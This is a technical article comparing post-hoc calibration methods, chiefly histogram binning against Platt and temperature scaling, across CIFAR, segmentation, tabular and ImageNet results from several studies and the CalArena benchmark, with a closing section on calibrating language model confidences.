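Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, tested histogram binning on four deep networks for CIFAR-10 and four for CIFAR-100. They compared it with temperature scaling and two related but more flexible methods, vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration. Vector scaling gives each class its own slope and intercept, and Dirichlet calibration applies a full linear transformation to the log-probabilities. They did not test Platt scaling itself. They used 5,000 images to recalibrate each network and 10,000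 to test it.

Gupta and Ramdas also argued for a stricter kind of calibration, which requires the probability to be accurate within each predicted class. Suppose a model tells half of its patients that they have disease A and the other half that they have disease B, each time with a probability of 0.6. If the model is right for 20 percent of the first group and all of the second, its probabilities are calibrated overall but off by 0.4 within each group. Gupta and Ramdas call the stricter condition top-label calibration, a name that Kumar and colleagues had used for the looser one.

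When a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 gave its top class a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, its accuracy matched its average confidence of 0.545. But among these predictions, it was right only about 20 percent of the time when it predicted one class and about 90 percent of the time when it predicted another.

The table gives the range over the four networks for each dataset. "Predicted-class ECE" is the binned ECE within each predicted class, and "worst gap" is the largest gap in any bin of any predicted class. The last column shows a version of histogram binning designed for the measure in that row.

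| Measure | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Histograms, rescaled to sum to one | Histograms designed for the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted-class ECE, CIFAR-10 | 0.023–0.029 | 0.022–0.027 | 0.019–0.021 | 0.012–0.020 | 0.018–0.021 |
| Predicted-class ECE, CIFAR-100 | 0.103–0.127 | 0.103–0.121 | 0.100–0.115 | 0.070–0.093 | 0.129–0.145 |
| Worst gap, CIFAR-10 | 0.275–0.771 | 0.227–0.771 | 0.264–0.773 | 0.140–0.411 | 0.071–0.107 |
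| Worst gap, CIFAR-100 | 0.273–0.436 | 0.231–0.300 | 0.235–0.277 | 0.266–0.397 | 0.257–0.291 |
| Per-class ECE, CIFAR-10 | 0.0044–0.0059 | 0.0042–0.0050 | 0.0035–0.0042 | 0.0039–0.0053 | 0.0027–0.0036 |
| Per-class ECE, CIFAR-100 | 0.0019–0.0024 | 0.0019–0.0023 | 0.0018–0.0021 | 0.0020–0.0024 | 0.0014–0.0016 |

Earlier studies had mostly tested the rescaled version. Leaving out the rescaling lowered the per-class ECE by 25 to 49 percent and gave the lowest per-class ECE of any method for all eight networks, with a tie for one of them. The distribution-free guarantee also covers only the version without rescaling. However, without rescaling, the class probabilities no longer sum to one.

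On CIFAR-100, the histograms designed for predicted-class ECE did worse than no recalibration. Each one uses only the images that the network assigns to one class, about 50, so with 15 bins there are only about three labels per bin. If every bin has at least $k$ labels, the theory bounds the average ECE by $\sqrt{1/(2k)}$, which is 0.41 for three labels.

The CIFAR-100 figures for predicted-class ECE are also noisy. If the 10,000 test images were spread evenly over 100 classes and 15 bins, each bin of each class would have about seven images, and the average of seven labels is typically off by around 0.1. Chance could therefore account for much of the measured error.

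The networks Gupta and Ramdas used are also atypical, because they were trained to minimise the Brier score, which left little miscalibration to correct. Temperature scaling made no measurable difference for two of the four CIFAR-10 networks.

### Medical images and street scenes

*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* compares histogram binning with six other methods on nine image datasets. The six are Platt scaling, temperature scaling, beta calibration, isotonic regression and two modified versions of temperature scaling, called selective scaling and Meta-Cal. Selective scaling fits one temperature for pixels that the network probably classified correctly and another for the rest. Meta-Cal gives very uncertain pixels a probability of 0.5.

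For typical pixels, binning was better calibrated than most alternatives, although Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression were comparable on most datasets. Temperature scaling did poorly on several datasets. For the worst output, only binning kept the error below 0.1 with a probability above 90 percent.

The published formula for the worst output puts smooth methods at a disadvantage because it compares each pixel's output with the observed frequency in that pixel's whole bin. Most pixels have probabilities near 0 or 1, so uniform-mass bins in the middle can be very wide. Suppose a bin contains outputs spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 and a smooth curve is exactly right for all of them. The frequency in the bin is 0.5, so the formula counts an error of 0.3 at either end. Histogram binning avoids this penalty because it gives every pixel in the bin the same output. Part of its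 lead on the worst output may come from the formula.

Binning can also change which pixels count as part of the object, because all pixels in a bin share an output and so all become either object or background. A bin can hold a tenth of all pixels. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted region and the true one. With ten bins, histogram binning lowered it by 9.1 percent on polyp images and 3.4 percent on thyroid scans. With 30 bins, the drops were 0.9 and 14.2 percent. Across the nine datasets, histogram binning lowered the score by an average of 1.4 percent with ten bins and 1.2 percent with 30, while Platt scaling raised it by 0.4 percent.

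### Scoring the whole prediction

Berta and colleagues judge recalibration by the drop in Brier score, which they call post-hoc improvement. For a map $g$ applied to a model $f$, it is

$$\Phi(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[(f(X)-Y)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(g(f(X))-Y)^2\right]$$

The Brier score is the sum of squared calibration error and refinement error, so this number reflects changes in both. Write $h = g(f(X))$ for the new output and $C$ for the true frequency at the old one. Since $h$ depends only on $f(X)$, the law of total variance gives

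$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid h)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid f(X))\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid h)\right]$$

The left side is the refinement error after recalibration, and the first term on the right is the refinement error before it. The last term is a variance, so it can't be negative, and recalibration therefore never lowers refinement error. For example, if two equally common scores have true frequencies of 0.2 and 0.6, the refinement error is (0.16 + 0.24)/2 = 0.20. Merging them into a single output of 0.4 raises it to 0.24, and the increase of 0.04 is the variance of 0.2 and 0.6. If the recalibration map is injective, no scores merge and the last term is zero.

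The improvement in Brier score is therefore the drop in squared calibration error minus the loss from merging. Platt scaling has no merging loss, so its improvement in Brier score estimates the drop in squared calibration error without bins, but does not show how much calibration error remains.

### CalArena's two-class results

CalArena contains 1,791 dataset-model pairs, of which 1,159 are two-class problems. Of those, 832 use older tabular models (six classical algorithms and two neural networks), 314 use recent tabular models, and 13 use vision networks. The benchmark ranks 20 entries on these problems, including the uncorrected model. Both versions of histogram binning have a target of ten bins.

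The table shows average improvements over the uncorrected model, multiplied by 100, so higher is better and a negative number means that recalibration made the score worse on average. Some software sums the Brier score over both classes, and if CalArena does, the Brier figures are twice what the definition above would give.

| Method | Brier, older tabular | Brier, recent tabular | Brier, vision | 15-bin ECE, older tabular | 15-bin ECE, recent tabular | 15-bin ECE, vision |
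|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 2.85 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.77 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 | 1.81 | 1.00 | 2.87 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 3.59 |
| Histogram, equal-width bins | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.36 | 2.13 | 1.22 | 3.42 |
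| Scaling-binning | −0.32 | −0.25 | 2.84 | 2.26 | 1.31 | 3.14 |
| Histogram, uniform-mass bins | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 | 2.44 | 1.27 | 2.44 |

Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on logits and beta calibration had the highest average winrates across the three groups. Quadratic scaling adds a squared term to the Platt curve to allow for unequal variances in the two classes' scores. Platt scaling on logits had the best winrate on the vision tasks, above 0.8.

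On both tabular groups, scaling-binning and uniform-mass histogram binning had the two worst average Brier scores of all 20 entries, but both were in the top three on 15-bin ECE. On the vision tasks, every method improved on the uncorrected network, and scaling-binning came fairly close to Platt scaling. Vision networks have more calibration error to remove, so binning can lose some information and still help. Many of the tabular classifiers were already close to calibrated, so recalibration could improve them only a little.

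The average gains on tabular data are small and vary a lot between datasets. For quadratic scaling on older models, the 95 percent interval is 0.36 ± 0.39, which includes zero. Winrates are a better guide to consistency, and on older models no method's winrate was much above 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the uncorrected models. Berta and colleagues report that the binning methods and Platt scaling on probabilities made those models worse by this measure. Equal-width histograms still have a slightly positive average gain, presumably because a few large gains outweigh many small losses.

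### Where binning loses information

On the older tabular models, the Brier score of scaling-binning is 0.0062 worse than that of Platt scaling on logits. Merging cases into ten bins adds only about 0.0008 to the Brier score when true frequencies are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but it can easily add more when positives are rare. Suppose nine tenths of the cases have a true frequency near zero and the rest range evenly from 0.1 to 1. The highest of ten uniform-mass bins then contains all the cases in the second group and gives them a single output. Their true frequencies have a variance of 0.0675, and they make up a tenth of the data, so merging them adds about 0.007 to the Brier score. Equal-width bins would divide these cases among nine bins and add less than 0.0001.

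This may be why equal-width bins do better than uniform-mass bins on tabular data. On the vision tasks, uniform-mass bins do better, probably because the networks' scores are so close to 0 or 1 that most cases fall into the first or last equal-width bin. Scores of 0.93 and 0.9999 then get the same output.

Platt scaling on probabilities also has difficulty with confident networks, because it treats 0.93 and 0.9999 as nearly the same input. On the vision tasks, its Brier score is 0.0231 worse than the logit version's. Neither version merges scores, so the whole difference is squared calibration error. Even if the benchmark reports twice the usual Brier score, the probability version has a root-mean-square calibration error of at least 0.10 over these tasks. Yet it ranks third on the 15-bin ECE, while the better-calibrated logit version ranks thirteenth.

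The appendix describes scaling-binning as histogram binning applied to the output of Platt scaling, which would mean averaging labels instead of curve values. But the benchmark uses the `uncertainty-calibration` package, and the log-loss results suggest that it tests the original method. A histogram outputs exactly 0 for a bin with no positives, and log-loss penalises this very heavily if a positive case later falls in that bin. Uniform-mass histograms worsened log-loss in all three groups, while scaling-binning improved it in all three, as expected if its outputs are averages of sigmoid values.

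Berta and colleagues conclude that smoothness matters, citing centred isotonic regression, which replaces the steps of isotonic regression with sloping lines. The centred version improved the Brier score by 0.0030 on older tabular models and 0.0021 on recent ones, compared with 0.0023 and 0.0015 for the ordinary version. On the two-class vision tasks, however, the ordinary version improved the score more, by 0.0302 compared with 0.0260.

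### Many classes

Binning can do far more damage when there are many classes. In CalArena, which uses the rescaled version of histogram binning, uniform-mass histograms cut accuracy by 74 percentage points and raised the Brier score by 0.65 across eight ImageNet networks, even though they lowered the top-label ECE by 0.028.

The collapse occurs because the bins are much larger than the classes. Each of the 1,000 classes makes up about 0.1 percent of the images, but the highest of ten uniform-mass bins holds 10 percent of them. Even if that bin contains every image of a class, the class's observed frequency there is only 1 percent. An average image lands in the highest bin for about 100 classes, and after rescaling none of them has a much higher probability than the others.

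The same limit applies to the rescaled histograms that had the lowest predicted-class ECE on CIFAR-100. With 15 uniform-mass bins, no class can get an output above about 0.15 before rescaling. Gupta and Ramdas compared the methods only on calibration measures, so the low ECE could have come with a large loss of accuracy.

Structured matrix scaling, a form of matrix scaling with penalties that depend on the numbers of classes and recalibration examples, did best on average on tasks with many classes. On the vision tasks other than ImageNet, it improved the Brier score by 0.052, while matrix scaling without penalties made the score 0.101 worse. Platt scaling applied to each class separately improved it by 0.045, and temperature scaling by 0.041. On ImageNet, temperature scaling gave a larger improvement than Platt scaling, 0.0032 compared with 0.0011.

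### Why the results seem to conflict with the theory

Histogram binning has a guarantee for every data distribution, even those where the true frequency jumps around without any pattern. Platt scaling has no such guarantee, but this does not imply that histogram binning will do better on a typical model. If the true curve is close to a sigmoid, as it seems to be for many of CalArena's models, Platt scaling needs to estimate only two numbers to fit it.

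The guarantee is also too loose to rank the methods. With 1,000 examples and ten bins, it bounds the average calibration error by 0.071, or 0.005 when squared. The squared bound is larger than almost all the Brier differences on the tabular data. The guarantee doesn't cover refinement error either, so histogram binning can meet it and still make the predictions worse.

The 15-bin ECE does not measure refinement error either. It compares average predictions with average labels within bins, and histogram binning makes nearly the same averages match on the recalibration set. Chance may add to binning's lead, because noise raises the binned ECE more when predictions fill more evaluation bins, and a histogram with ten outputs can fill at most ten. With 1,000 test cases and an average label variance of 0.15, noise alone gives a calibrated model a binned ECE of about 0.031 if its predictions fill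 ten bins evenly and 0.038 if they fill fifteen. The difference of 0.007 exceeds the gap of 0.004 between uniform-mass histograms and Platt scaling on recent tabular models, and is almost half the gap of 0.017 on older ones. Cancellation within the evaluation bins has the opposite effect, making smooth curves look better than they are.

A calibration measure without bins gives a different ranking. The Kuiper metric is the distance between the highest and lowest points of a running total of the differences between label and prediction, with the test cases sorted by prediction. Divided by the number of cases, this distance is in effect an estimate of the Cutoff Calibration Error. On both tabular groups, scaling-binning and both kinds of histogram binning scored worse than the uncorrected models, by 0.0023 to 0.0089. Platt scaling on logits improved the metric by 0.0035 on one group and 0.0082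 on the other. So binning's advantage in CalArena depends on the choice of calibration measure, even before refinement error is considered.

### The case for binning

The strongest argument for binning is that anyone can check its outputs. Suppose a binned model has ten possible outputs and 5,000 test cases, 500 for each output. If 375 of the 500 cases with an output of 0.75 are positive, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 0.71 to 0.79. The interval is valid whatever the shape of the true curve. This check doesn't work for Platt scaling, because its outputs are continuous. CalArena's Brier scores don't provide it either, because they measure how much calibration error a method removes rather than how much remains.

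Someone who has to justify each stated probability to a regulator or a patient may prefer scaling-binning despite its slightly worse Brier score. In CalArena's two-class tasks, its score was between 0.005 and 0.006 worse than that of Platt scaling on logits.

Binning might do better with better settings. CalArena uses the same number of bins for every recalibration set, although the best number grows with the size of the set. It also runs nearly every other method with fixed settings, and Berta and colleagues acknowledge that some methods could benefit from tuning. CalArena's rankings could also change for narrower goals such as top-label calibration.

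The vision results are based on little data. The 13 two-class vision pairs come from three datasets, and five of them are CIFAR-10 networks whose ten classes the benchmark groups into animals and machines. The rankings also call for some caution because CalArena comes from the same researchers who invented quadratic scaling and structured matrix scaling, two of the methods that do best on it. They have published the code and the model predictions, so others can check the rankings.

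### Language models

CalArena does not include language models, whose calibration Berta and colleagues describe as an open challenge. A language model chooses the next word or word fragment from so many options that only a few recalibration methods are practical.

Recalibration is simpler when a language model gives a single confidence for each answer. The label is whether the answer was right, so every two-class method applies, as in the grouped binning of Manggala and colleagues. CalArena's rankings may not hold here. If the model outputs only round confidences such as 0.8 or 0.9, a histogram can give each value its own bin and lose no information, which removes the main disadvantage of binning in CalArena. If the confidence comes from the model's internal probabilities and varies continuously, the trade-off between smooth curves and bins is the same as for other classifiers.
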